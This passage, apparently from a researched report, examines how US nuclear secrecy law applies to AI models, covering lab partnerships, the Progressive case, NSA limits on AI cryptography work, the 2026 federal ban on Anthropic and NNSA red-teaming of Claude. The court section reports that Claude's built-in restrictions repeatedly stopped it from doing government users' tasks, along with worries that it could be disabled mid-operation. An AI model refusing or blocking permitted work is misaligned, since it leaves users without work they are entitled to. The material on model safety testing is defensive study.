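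A company can also hire former officials from the weapons program as advisers. They know which office can answer a question, what a reviewer is likely to release, and whether a proposed test resembles anything a weapon maker would do. Their nondisclosure agreements still bind them after they leave the program, so they can't share the secrets they remember or use them to grade a model's answers. They also can't read new classified reports without a current clearance. The company therefore values them largely for their judgment and their contacts, and critics are worried partly by those contacts.

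### What the company gains

Critics of these partnerships fear that private firms will acquire sensitive data and too much influence over the laboratories. Venado is a weaker example of the data risk than it first appears, because a model doesn't learn from the questions it answers. Someone would have to train it on the material and then move the new weights to OpenAI. Keating writes that information from more than 1,000 American nuclear tests is now training data for AI, but not that OpenAI receives it. If the laboratory trained its copy of o3 on Restricted Data, the new weights would probably be Restricted Data too, and OpenAI could not use them in its public models.

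OpenAI gets more from its unclassified work with the laboratories than from its classified work. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) reports that more than 1,000 scientists at an event across nine laboratories tried AI models on problems from their own fields and gave structured feedback to guide future development. Such feedback is valuable to a company, and little of it needs to be secret to be useful. The memorandum that OpenAI and the department signed in December 2025 sets up a framework for sharing information and leaves the details of each project to later agreements.

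*A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, by Jacob Wentz of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, explains why companies want such material. They are running short of good public text to train on, and the laboratories have decades of scientific records and can produce new data with their simulations. Congress has given the Department of Energy $150 million to work with industry on AI models for science. The administration has also proposed an American Science Cloud that would let government, universities and companies share data more easily.

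Wentz is mainly concerned that this sharing creates more places to attack. A spy who can't get into a weapons laboratory might steal its data from a company with weaker security. Classified weapons systems stay on closed networks (though even those are not immune to attack), but companies and laboratories often prepare data and train models in less restricted places nearby. A thief looking for commercial AI secrets there could also come across information related to nuclear work.

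American officials could also misread such a theft. If they found an intruder near systems connected with nuclear weapons, they might conclude that a foreign state was preparing to act against the arsenal and respond much more strongly than they would to industrial espionage. The risk of such a response might discourage some attackers, as Wentz acknowledges, but only those who know what they have broken into.

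The cleared employees are another possible target because they move between a guarded laboratory and an ordinary office and know things their colleagues don't. Contractors have long posed the same problem for the clearance system, so this risk is probably easier to manage than that of a shared cloud.

The evidence for influence is more public. OpenAI announced the Los Alamos deal at a meeting in Washington attended by its chief executive, Sam Altman, members of Congress and representatives of the Trump administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). Its product chief was due to give an off-the-record demonstration of unreleased capabilities there. On the day it announced the December memorandum, the company sent the White House science policy recommendations that called access to advanced AI models essential to faster discovery.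 Government suppliers routinely do this, but it meant that the officials who decide how much the laboratories should rely on AI were hearing a lot from a company that provides it.

The laboratory already relies on the model to some extent. Grider told Keating that he was surprised "how fast people became dependent on it". Aric Hagberg, who leads the laboratory's computational sciences division, said that, for the first time on a large scale, "we find ourselves not in a leadership role". A laboratory in that position may find it harder to insist on conditions the company dislikes. Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors the Livermore laboratory, argues in *Project Genesis at LLNL* that the combination of classified data, experimental facilities and weapons computing there deserves close public attention as the Genesis Mission expands.

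Supporters of the partnerships point to benefits for the laboratories. Wentz expects AI to help find faults in the nuclear stockpile before they become serious and to detect intrusions as they happen. Lang's less reactive explosive would make weapons safer to handle. Los Alamos also depends less on OpenAI than a cloud customer would, because the copy of o3 on Venado can keep running if the company changes its prices or its public models.

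Wentz recommends strict approval and identity checks for anyone who wants access to the shared science data, with the most sensitive information kept inside the laboratories. He also wants Congress to renew the law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks. He wants the government to treat the leading AI companies as critical infrastructure, which would give them faster warnings and more help after an attack. These measures would make theft harder, but the public would still not know which uses OpenAI has reviewed at Los Alamos, or whether it has ever turned one down.

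## When a private company's own work becomes a nuclear secret

OpenAI's cleared researchers at Los Alamos can tell from a document's markings that it is secret, but no one marks the answers a model gives in a company's own offices. If an engineer without a clearance asks a new model a hard question about weapons, the model might combine scattered public facts into an answer that a weapons laboratory would keep secret. Under the born-secret doctrine, that answer may be Restricted Data even though its sources were public, and the engineer may be breaking the law by showing it to a colleague.

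The doctrine's scope is uncertain. An American court nearly decided the question in 1979, in a case about a magazine article, but the case ended before a final ruling.

### What the Atomic Energy Act forbids

The main criminal provision is the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*. It applies to anyone who has Restricted Data, "lawfully or unlawfully", and passes it to another person. The penalty depends on that person's state of mind. Someone who means to injure the United States, or to give any foreign nation an advantage, can go to prison for life. Someone who only has "reason to believe" that the data will be put to such a use faces up to ten years, a fine of up to $50,000, or both. The foreign nation need not be hostile. (The list of covered objects includes a "model", though Congress in 1954 presumably had in mind something one could put on a table.)

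Acquiring Restricted Data is a crime under the neighboring section only if the person intends to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. The statute does not apply the looser "reason to believe" test to receiving, although Zhang and Henderson do. An engineer without that intent who gets a dangerous answer from the company's model during a safety test therefore commits no crime under that section by receiving it, and the legal risk begins when the engineer passes the answer on.

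A stricter rule applies to current and former government contractors and their employees. Under the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data*, they commit an offense if they knowingly give Restricted Data to an unauthorized person and have reason to believe that it is Restricted Data, even if they expect no harm. OpenAI has a contract with the Department of War, so its employees seem to be covered, even those who have never seen classified information. A court might limit the offense to data the employee got through government work, but the wording contains no such limit.

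An uncleared engineer's best protection is not knowing whether an answer is right, because someone who can't tell has little reason to believe that the answer is Restricted Data. Safety work weakens this protection. Once NNSA has told a company which subjects are sensitive, the company can't as easily claim that it didn't know.

The government can also seek an injunction against anyone who "is about to" violate the Act, as it did in 1979.

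### A magazine article about the hydrogen bomb

Howard Morland, a writer, interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees and collected public information about the hydrogen bomb. He used this material to write "The H-Bomb Secret", an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin. According to Zhang and Henderson, his material was public, but combining it revealed an advance in nuclear physics that was not widely known.

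The government argued that the danger lay in setting out "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". Its case did not depend on where the facts came from. Selecting from public facts can itself add information. If the open literature contains 1,000 statements on a subject and a designer needs ten of them, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose the ten. A list of the right ten can therefore carry up to 78 bits of information, even though every statement on it is public. The real figure would be much lower, because any physicist could discard most of the 1,000 at once. But the selection would still add something, and selection is a large part of what a language model does when it answers a question.

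On 9 March 1979, after hearing both parties, Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary restraining order. According to his opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the order barred the magazine, its employees and its agents from disclosing "in any manner" any Restricted Data in the article. It covered conversation as well as print, so Morland could not freely discuss what he had worked out for himself. Warren wanted the order to last as short a time as possible and scheduled a fuller hearing for a week later.

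The Progressive accepted that press freedom has limits, but argued that the article would not cause the "immediate, direct, and irreparable harm" that could justify stopping publication. The court heard part of the dispute in secret. The magazine's lawyers obtained clearances to read the government's classified filings, but could not discuss them with Morland and his editors, who had no clearances. Warren granted a preliminary injunction on 28 March. Zhang and Henderson write that he did so with some apprehension.

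A preliminary injunction applies only until a trial, and this case never went to trial. While the magazine's appeal was pending, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much the same information, and the government dropped the case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), dated 1 October, gives the outcome only as "dismissed", without reasons. *The Progressive* ran the article in November.

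Writers disagree about how much the case matters today. Zhang and Henderson call it "not binding", while Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, says that Warren's opinion still provides precedent for later decisions on classification. Both can be right, because a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, but a judge with an urgent request from the Department of Energy and few other rulings to consult would probably give it a lot of weight.

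### The student and the laboratory

Three years before the injunction, John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information. He wanted to show that the government should guard plutonium better. He called himself a below-average physics student and reasoned that "if I could design a bomb, almost any intelligent person could". According to Zhang and Henderson, the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute.

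Livermore had already tried something similar under more controlled conditions. In the Nth Country Experiment, which began in 1964, the laboratory asked a few young physicists with doctorates but no weapons experience or access to secrets to design a usable nuclear explosive from open sources. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory took seriously. It classified the results, and the public saw only a heavily censored report decades later.

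Both exercises used public sources to produce a document that the public could not see, so outsiders could not check the designs. They had to infer the designs' quality from the government's reaction, which is weak evidence because an official who is unsure whether a student's design would work has good reason to keep it secret anyway. The experiment is better evidence than Phillips's paper because Livermore's weapons designers could assess it properly. But its participants were professional physicists who worked for years, so it supports a weaker conclusion than Phillips's claim about "almost any intelligent person".

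Zhang and Henderson use Phillips as a benchmark for AI. They argue that a model becomes more likely to produce Restricted Data as its general ability approaches that of a physics undergraduate. By late 2026 the leading companies' models were good enough at breaking codes to alarm an intelligence agency, so this standard now excludes few of them. Phillips also argued that a design can't become a bomb without plutonium, so the plutonium should be protected. Zhang and Henderson reach a similar view. They suggest that if ordinary people can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps put more effort into controlling the later stages of building a weapon than into restricting information.

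### Whether a model can be born secret

Zhang and Henderson argue that if a model explains how to build a nuclear bomb, its reply "may well be communicating restricted data". They see a high chance that the law would treat the reply as restricted data even if the model assembled it from public sources. They add that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian reactors, could subpoena a developer to examine what its model produces.

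Zhang and Henderson make a more tentative claim about models whose developers have made the weights public and whose users can remove any filters. They think such a model, or perhaps only the part of the weights that holds the information, might be secret from the moment of training if people can retrieve nuclear secrets embedded in it. If the developer keeps the weights private and can filter the outputs, perhaps only the outputs are secret.

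This distinction makes practical sense, because a company can shut down a service but can't recall a file that people have copied. It is less convincing as a reading of the rules. The Department of Energy's Part 1045 defines classified matter as anything, physical or electronic, that "contains or reveals classified information". A filter limits who can get the information out, but the file still contains it. If embedded secrets make weights classified, they should do so on a company's private servers too. The company would then be keeping classified matter on unapproved computers, among staff without clearances. A court might well avoid that awkward result by holding that weights are not classified matter in either case.

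A model that has memorized a fact is also different from one that can work it out. A model is a bit like a physics library and a clever reader combined, and nobody classifies either of those, even though together they can produce secrets. A company also couldn't easily find and delete the responsible weights, as Zhang and Henderson's narrower version would require, because a model's knowledge of a subject is usually spread over many weights.

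Even a model's outputs are more complicated than an article. Suppose an engineer asks a model for a secret quantity 100 times and gets 20 different values about equally often, one of them correct. The set narrows the possibilities a little, but a reader who picks one value has only a 5% chance of being right. Someone who marks the correct value adds log₂(20), or about 4.3 bits, of information and discloses the secret much more clearly than the model did. If the model instead gives the correct value 90 times out of 100, a reader can pick it out by its frequency. Whether a single reply "communicates" Restricted Data may therefore depend on the other replies, which perhaps neither the user nor the company has seen.

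### Intent

The Act's penalties depend on what a person intended or had reason to believe, and a model's developer usually means no harm. Zhang and Henderson think this defense is weaker than it looks. In their reading, once the government had shown that the article could be harmful, Warren more or less assumed that the magazine's editors had "reason to believe" so, without separately examining what they believed. A court could treat an AI company the same way, especially one that had issued warnings. They quote Anthropic, which wrote in October 2024 that its models were "substantially closer" to posing real risks in areas that included nuclear weapons.

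The analogy is imperfect because the editors had a particular text, and the government had told them what was wrong with it. A general prediction that models will become dangerous does not give a company reason to believe that a particular reply to a particular user "will be utilized" to injure the country. Under the statute's wording, it is not enough to believe that the reply could be used that way. Most people who ask about nuclear weapons are students or people who have just watched the news.

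Intent matters less when a developer releases a model's weights. A release has a date, a known file and an unlimited audience that certainly includes foreign governments, and "an advantage to any foreign nation" is enough under the Act. If NNSA had tested the model and warned the developer privately, the developer would be in nearly the same position as the editors. An injunction would also work better against a release than against a chat service, because a judge can forbid a release in one sentence, while an order to stop a chat service from ever giving a certain answer would have to describe that answer.

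If courts treat warnings as proof of knowledge, a company that tests carefully and publishes its worries is easier to prosecute than one that never tests, which seems a bad incentive. Zhang and Henderson propose that the government set clear thresholds and tell developers how to evaluate their models, with a process that small companies can use as well as large ones.

### The First Amendment

An order that stops speech before it happens is a prior restraint, and American courts are much more suspicious of it than of punishment afterward. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that a government scheme to classify AI research, modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, would be a "classic prior restraint", presumptively unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The court in *The Progressive* had relied on almost the same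 wording.

The word "immediate" makes nuclear cases harder for the government. A company's lawyer could use OpenAI's argument about physical obstacles to oppose an injunction, because a danger that would require years of work and a uranium plant is not immediate. Warren granted his injunction anyway. A modern judge might do the same if they thought that wrongly refusing one would be impossible to correct.

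Mark and Scher also think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms, and text that people create by using a model as a tool, but probably not weights. They draw partly on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s case in which an academic challenged the license he needed to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The district court sided with him. On appeal, as Mark and Scher read the opinion, the judges declined to treat a program as speech when it is in a form that instructs a machine and is not meant for human readers. Weights resemble that form because nobody reads them. But *Bernstein* does not bind other courts either, and Mark and Scher consider the constitutional status of software unsettled.

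Combined with Zhang and Henderson's argument, this means the Act applies most clearly to a model's written answers, which have the strongest constitutional protection, and least clearly to its weights, which have the weakest. The government would therefore have a hard time with either. I would guess that weights are the better target, because a judge who is unsure about the statute can still see that releasing them is irreversible.

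Mark and Scher expect most new controls on AI to need an act of Congress. Nuclear information is an exception, because Congress passed the relevant law in 1954.

### What a company may do with its own answers

Part 1045 makes the doctrine less automatic for private work than its name suggests. According to the eCFR's *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify information that a private party generated without a government contract. They must do so in writing and may not delegate the task. The department must then publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice can leave out all details and must protect the private party's interests as well as national security. The department used this power in 2001 to classify part of a privately developed laser process for enriching uranium.

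This leaves the company's position unclear until the Secretary signs. Either the signature makes the answer secret and the company is free until then, or the answer was secret all along and the signature only confirms it. The phrase "may classify" favors the first reading, but the Act's definition covers "all data" on weapons design, and the department presumes secrecy until it decides otherwise. A careful company would follow the second reading, because a regulation can't narrow a criminal statute.

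In practice, the review duties in Part 1045 mainly affect cleared staff, but they apply to "any person", including a corporation, who generates material that potentially contains Restricted Data. Read literally, they also cover an uncleared engineer who writes test questions from library books, if the questions might contain Restricted Data. Such an engineer has more freedom than a cleared colleague mostly because textbook questions rarely come close to Restricted Data, and because nobody has told the engineer which information is restricted.

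| What the company does | What the rules require | Likely risk for a company without secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Writes test questions | Review if they might contain Restricted Data | Low for textbook material |
| Stores the model's answers | Protection at the highest level they might need | Little criminal risk, but hard to comply |
| Shows them to colleagues | Authorized readers only, if they are Restricted Data | Higher if the company is a government contractor or knows the answers are right |
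| Publishes them | Review by the Department of Energy first | An injunction, or prosecution in a bad case |
| Releases the weights | Unsettled | Impossible to undo |

The rules are poorly suited to storing an AI company's test logs. A working paper needs a full review once it is more than 180 days old or leaves the group that produced it. A company that tests its model on nuclear questions and keeps the logs for a year would exceed the 180-day limit. To comply, it would need a trained derivative classifier, which a company with no classified work is unlikely to have. It would also have to withhold the logs from its own staff, including the engineer who typed the questions.

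The Act punishes disclosure, but none of these provisions creates a separate duty to report a worrying answer. The duty to submit material for review has much the same effect, though, because the company has to show the answer to an official to find out whether it may keep it.

Before it has anything to submit, a company can write to the director of the Office of Classification with a question about the rules, as any person may. The director tries to reply within 60 days. Under the regulation, no one will face retribution for asking. The first letter should presumably describe the kind of material without including the material itself, because an ordinary letter or e-mail is not an approved way to send Restricted Data.

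The reply may still be of little help. Part 1045 defines nuclear weapons, documents and "matter" but not AI models or weights, and Zhang and Henderson's call for guidance suggests that developers had none when the paper was written. If an official does review a model's answer, calling it classified confirms that the model was at least partly right. Foreign governments would also learn from the Federal Register notice, even without details, that some private party had recently produced a nuclear secret. If only a few companies could have done so, those governments would know which ones to look at.

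The company has some protection against arbitrary decisions. Officials may not classify information to restrain competition, avoid embarrassment or hide a violation of law. They must also consider how widely known a fact already is, which may help the company as models improve. If five companies' models and two downloadable ones give the same correct answer, classifying it at one company would seem to accomplish little. These limits, like the requirements for the Secretary's signature and public notice, are in Part 1045 and would lapse if that regulation expired.

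State law is unlikely to fill the gaps. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB-1047, which would have made developers liable for mass casualties from nuclear and other weapons, but the governor vetoed it. Zhang and Henderson argue that the Atomic Energy Act might have overridden the nuclear part anyway, because federal authority over nuclear secrets may be exclusive.

A sensible company avoids learning more than it needs. It can leave the dangerous questions to NNSA, build its own safeguards from something like the risk indicators, and decline to grade its model's answers on sensitive steps. This keeps the company within the law, but the people who know the model best never find out how good those answers are.

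### Cryptography and the National Security Agency

In December 2026 AI companies faced a similar dispute over code-breaking. Raphael Satter of Reuters reported on 6 December that the National Security Agency (NSA), which does eavesdropping and code-breaking for the American government, was considering sweeping limits on the companies' cryptography research, according to Constantin's *NSA weighs security clearances for AI cryptography work, Reuters reports* (2026). Two anonymous sources told Satter that under the proposals, people in the AI industry would need clearances for sensitive cryptography work, commercial users would face limits on using AI to find weaknesses in encryption, and the agency would see significant findings first. Geo News ran the Reuters text as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

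The sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal rules, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply.

Giving the government a first look has a close nuclear parallel, since the Department of Energy also reviews potentially secret work before publication. The clearance proposal is more unusual because employees would need clearances to do their company's own research, with no government secret involved, whereas in the nuclear cases clearances let them read the government's secrets. Reuters noted that the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. One of the sources said that some foreign cryptographers feared the government would classify their work and then forbid them to see it. A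 foreign engineer whose model's answer became Restricted Data would face the same problem.

The government's legal position is different too. The Atomic Energy Act doesn't cover ordinary encryption, and if Mark and Scher are right, a compulsory scheme would need clear authorization from Congress. It would also face the objection Bernstein raised to the licensing of Snuffle. The government tried to control the use and export of encryption in the 1990s and eventually failed.

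On the other hand, the NSA could more easily argue that the danger is immediate. Someone who learns of a flaw in a widely used code needs only a computer to exploit it, whereas a bomb design is useless without fissile material. Yet the government has a strong secrecy statute for bomb designs and may have none for cryptographic flaws. Secrecy also does more harm in cryptography, because people who know about a flaw can replace the code, while publishing a warhead design would bring no comparable benefit. After the NSA and American technology firms announced on 2 December that at least one important protocol was weaker than people had believed, Google and Mozilla sped up their move to better encryption.

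Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the effort was doomed because foreign companies would do the research anyway. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause and that, by some estimates, Chinese models were only 90 days behind.

His view has some historical support. Mark and Scher recall that physicists, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, began withholding nuclear results before the government required it. One of the unpublished results showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and spent the war trying to obtain heavy water instead. Secrecy helped only because the German scientists made a mistake, and AI companies abroad may not make a similar one.

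OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that officials were right to decide "who sees what when" in code-breaking research. The day before the Reuters report, OpenAI and Anthropic had said in a joint statement that they were restricting customers' ability to find weaknesses in widely used cryptography. As long as the companies cooperate, the government doesn't have to show a court what authority it has, and the limits of that authority remain as uncertain as when it dropped the case against *The Progressive*.

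## The 2026 federal ban on Anthropic and the nuclear tests

No law required NNSA to test Claude, or Anthropic to supply it, so either could end the arrangement at any time. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology because of a dispute between the company and the Pentagon that was unrelated to the nuclear tests. NNSA soon told its teams to pause work that involved Claude.

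### The quarrel with the Pentagon

In the fall of 2025, the Department of War told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to comply.

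Nuclear weapons came up in the dispute only as a hypothetical. A defense official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the Pentagon's technology chief had asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a missile heading for the United States. According to the official, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic called the account "patently false" and said it had agreed to missile defense uses. In court, Under Secretary of War Emil Michael described a similar exchange, in which the company's leaders said the department would have to call and ask permission for an exception to one of the limits. Michael dated the exchange to December 2025, while the newspaper's official dated it to January, so there may have been two conversations.

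The administration held that a supplier should not limit what the military may lawfully do. Michael added in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. He also wrote that the company's leaders had questioned the use of Claude in one operation and that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Anthropic replied that it left military decisions to the Pentagon, but that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law did not account for AI. The government did not dispute the evidence Anthropic gave the court that it cannot access or alter a model once the military has installed it.

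### The order and the label

The president's order and the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label are separate measures, and only the order applied to NNSA. In the order, which he posted on social media, Trump told all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave six months to agencies that needed time to replace it, such as the Pentagon.

About an hour later, Hegseth announced the label in a post of his own and barred any company that does business with the military from commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally applied the label under two laws. The first, from 2010, lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems if an adversary might use its products for sabotage. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that this law does not let him exclude a company from work for other agencies. Anthropic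 had to challenge the label under the second, a 2018 law on supply-chain security, in the federal appeals court in Washington.

### Whether the nuclear tests stopped

In the week after the order, an NNSA spokesperson told the Exchange Monitor, a trade publication, that the Department of Energy was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". The spokesperson did not mention the nuclear tests. Salem (2026) reported the statement on 6 March in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, which also mentioned the earlier joint work on the conversation classifier.

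Documents that the government later gave the court show that NNSA told its teams to "pause work" on NNSA-funded projects that used Anthropic's models and sent "stop-work" orders to Anthropic itself. Earlier, on the day after Trump's post, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had refused a request to authorize a Claude model.

NNSA's instruction probably covered the nuclear tests, since red-teaming a model requires using it. But the agency may have had other work in mind. According to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now*, Claude was available throughout the Livermore laboratory, which employs nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers. Anthropic had also announced a partnership with the Department of Energy under the Genesis Mission. The announcement listed the nuclear classifier among "past projects", so the joint work to build it may have ended before the ban. The tests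 seem to have been ongoing, because Anthropic's February system card still described them in the present tense.

The president's order was in force for 34 days. Judge Rita Lin's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026), issued on 26 March in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, took effect on 2 April. It barred the agencies in the case from carrying out the president's order or maintaining any instruction based on it. The Department of Energy was one of those agencies, according to the law firm Kilpatrick's alert, *Anthropic Granted Preliminary Injunction by Federal Court Regarding “Supply Chain Risk” Designation*. NNSA therefore had to withdraw its pause, but it didn't have to resume testing, because Lin left agencies free to do anything they could lawfully have done before the president's order.

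On 6 April, the government reported to the court that it had complied. A summary on Mondaq, a publisher of legal briefings, says agencies were restoring access to Anthropic's products and telling contractors to reinstate them. MLex's *US says it's in compliance with injunction blocking Anthropic risk designation* (2026) describes only agencies outside the Pentagon notifying their staff and distributing copies of the injunction. Even the Mondaq summary concerns products that people use in their daily work. An agency can restore access to a chatbot in an afternoon, but to resume the nuclear tests, NNSA would need available specialists and, for a new model, a new copy in a classified environment.

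In its April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that unnamed government organizations had tested the model for risks that included nuclear ones. It announced the model on 7 April, five days after the injunction took effect. If NNSA was among the testers and finished before the announcement, it must have done its testing before the order, during the pause or in those five days. Any of these is possible, but it seems at least as likely that another organization did the nuclear testing.

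In the June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) wrote that outside evaluators test different versions of its models, including some without the training that makes them refuse harmful requests. NNSA would want such a version, but the card's opening summary of risks covers only autonomy, chemical weapons and biological weapons. The ban may not be the reason nuclear risks are missing, since Anthropic had removed them from its policy three days before Trump's order.

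NNSA halted at least some work with Anthropic in March and was free to resume in April. The public record does not show whether that work included the nuclear tests, or whether NNSA has tested any Claude model since.

### The rulings of August and September

On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had acted unlawfully. She found that the order, Hegseth's announcement and the label under the 2010 law were retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and that the company had no chance to respond beforehand. She gave weight to the fact that Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security days before calling it a threat, and that Michael wrote to the company the day after the formal label that "we are very close here" on a contract.

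Lin separately ruled against the Department of Energy and seven other civilian agencies because they had ordered an end to their use of Anthropic's products. On the same claim, she ruled in favor of five agencies, including NASA, because the record didn't show that they had made a final decision. In her account of how agencies responded, the only Department of Energy action she describes is NNSA's instructions, so she seems to have treated those instructions as ending the relationship, although NNSA had used the word "pause".

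The label under the 2018 law stayed in force. The appeals court in Washington had refused in April to suspend it (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The administration was divided. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in early September, "We trust Anthropic". Michael replied a day later that the company was still a designated risk (Curi, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, 2026).

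On 25 September the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that having Claude in its systems was a risk. The judges pointed out that Anthropic's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. They also found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for regulating AI.

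| Measure | Whom it covered | Position after September 2026 | Meaning for NNSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's order | All federal agencies | Agencies may not carry it out | NNSA may work with Anthropic again |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings | Every company that does business with the military | Unlawful | Contractors that run the laboratories may deal with Anthropic |
| Label under the 2010 law | Suppliers to sensitive military systems | Unlawful | None directly |
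| Label under the 2018 law | The Pentagon and its contractors | In force | Possible limits on Pentagon projects at the laboratories |

The surviving label could affect the weapons laboratories because they also do work for the Pentagon. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told the California court that the measures would not stop a Pentagon contractor from using Claude on other federal work. That statement concerned the label under the 2010 law, but if the government takes the same view of the surviving label, Livermore could use Claude on an NNSA project but not on a Pentagon one.

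The legal position could still change. The two courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted, and the government's appeal against Lin's March injunction had been on hold until the ruling in Washington. If a higher court accepts the September majority's account of the motive, it might let the government enforce at least part of the president's order. For now, the rulings don't stop NNSA from testing Claude. They also don't require testing, because the case was about Anthropic's speech and its right to compete for government work.

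### What survives a break and what decays

Anthropic keeps the conversation classifier. It presumably keeps the list of risk indicators too, unless NNSA reserved the right to ask for it back.

But the list will get out of date as models learn to help with new tasks and as people find new ways to ask. Suppose that every three months, 5% of the harmful conversations that the classifier would have caught move to subjects or wording that the list doesn't cover. The detection rate would then be

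0.948 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.77

after a year, so the classifier would miss about 23 harmful conversations in 100 instead of five. Anthropic would not notice this by repeating its 2025 test, because it wrote those prompts from NNSA's examples, and the score would still be 94.8%. Someone would have to write new prompts about what the list lacks, and the people best able to do that mostly work for NNSA or its laboratories. They are also the people who could tell Anthropic whether a doubtful prompt is harmful.

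Test results lose their value faster, because each describes only one model. Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 between its February and June cards, so by June a nuclear test of February's Opus 4.6 was four models out of date. In the June card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" in chemical and biological weapons. It was able to reach that conclusion through its own tests and those of outside evaluators. If it still runs no nuclear tests of its own, a break with NNSA leaves it without a comparable way to learn whether its models could help someone build nuclear weapons.

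The government loses access to Anthropic's newest models unless it has another route, perhaps the voluntary federal testing framework of June 2026. It keeps any copies it already has, so NNSA could presumably keep studying an old Claude model for years. To study a new one with classified questions, NNSA needs Anthropic to deliver the files, and the president's order appeared to forbid NNSA staff from using even the public version.

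In the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers to choose from. That is a good argument for intelligence analysis software, since a rival's model can do the same job, but a weak one for safety tests, because testing OpenAI's model does not show what Claude can do. The ban removed Claude from government computers but left it available to the public, including anyone who might want help with a weapon. If officials distrusted Anthropic, they had more reason to test Claude, although they would also have needed to check that the copy they received matched the one on sale.

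By the time of the ban, the Pentagon had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The company still needed the Department of Energy's approval to see Restricted Data, but it had completed much of the work. Under the ban, Anthropic would probably lose its facility clearance eventually, because a company that no agency will deal with has no sponsor. Its employees would lose their need to know sooner.

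Other parts of the government returned to Anthropic quickly. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency was deploying Mythos in April, although that agency belongs to the Pentagon and the label under the 2018 law was in force. NNSA could probably restart its tests fairly quickly too, if its leaders wanted to and Anthropic still agreed. The two could also protect the exchange a little by agreeing in advance that NNSA will keep sending corrections to the list for a year after any break. This would require very little of the agency, but a president who ordered all dealings to stop could still prevent it until a court blocked the order.

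## Secret federal testing of new models since 2024

President Biden tried to make this kind of work permanent in October 2024, when NNSA had been testing Claude for about six months. He signed a national security memorandum, NSM-25, that divided the testing of advanced AI models among several agencies. The government has since tested many more models, and in 2026 President Trump set up a standing program, with secret standards, that measures how well models can hack computers. The instructions for nuclear testing were among the most detailed in 2024, but no public instructions for it now exist.

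### The 2024 memorandum

Biden put the AI Safety Institute, an office of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in charge of voluntary unclassified tests and of dealing with the companies, except on nuclear risk. The White House assigned that to the Department of Energy, acting mainly through NNSA, and gave it 120 days to "seek to develop" a way to test models quickly and systematically. The testing facilities had to run both classified and unclassified tests, "including using restricted data and relevant classified threat information". NNSA also had to write automated tests, build an interface for human red-teamers, and set up the technical and legal means to move a company's model into the facilities quickly.

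By about April 2025, the department had to complete an initial evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of NNSA receiving it. Testers had to try the model without significant changes and, where appropriate, after further training that might bring out more of its ability.

The department also had to report to the President at least once a year, summarizing the findings on every model, judging whether the testing tools were good enough, and recommending whether corrective action was needed. Such action could include steps to prevent a model from disclosing Restricted Data in breach of the Atomic Energy Act. So by 2024 the White House was already treating it as a practical possibility that a company's model could reveal nuclear secrets.

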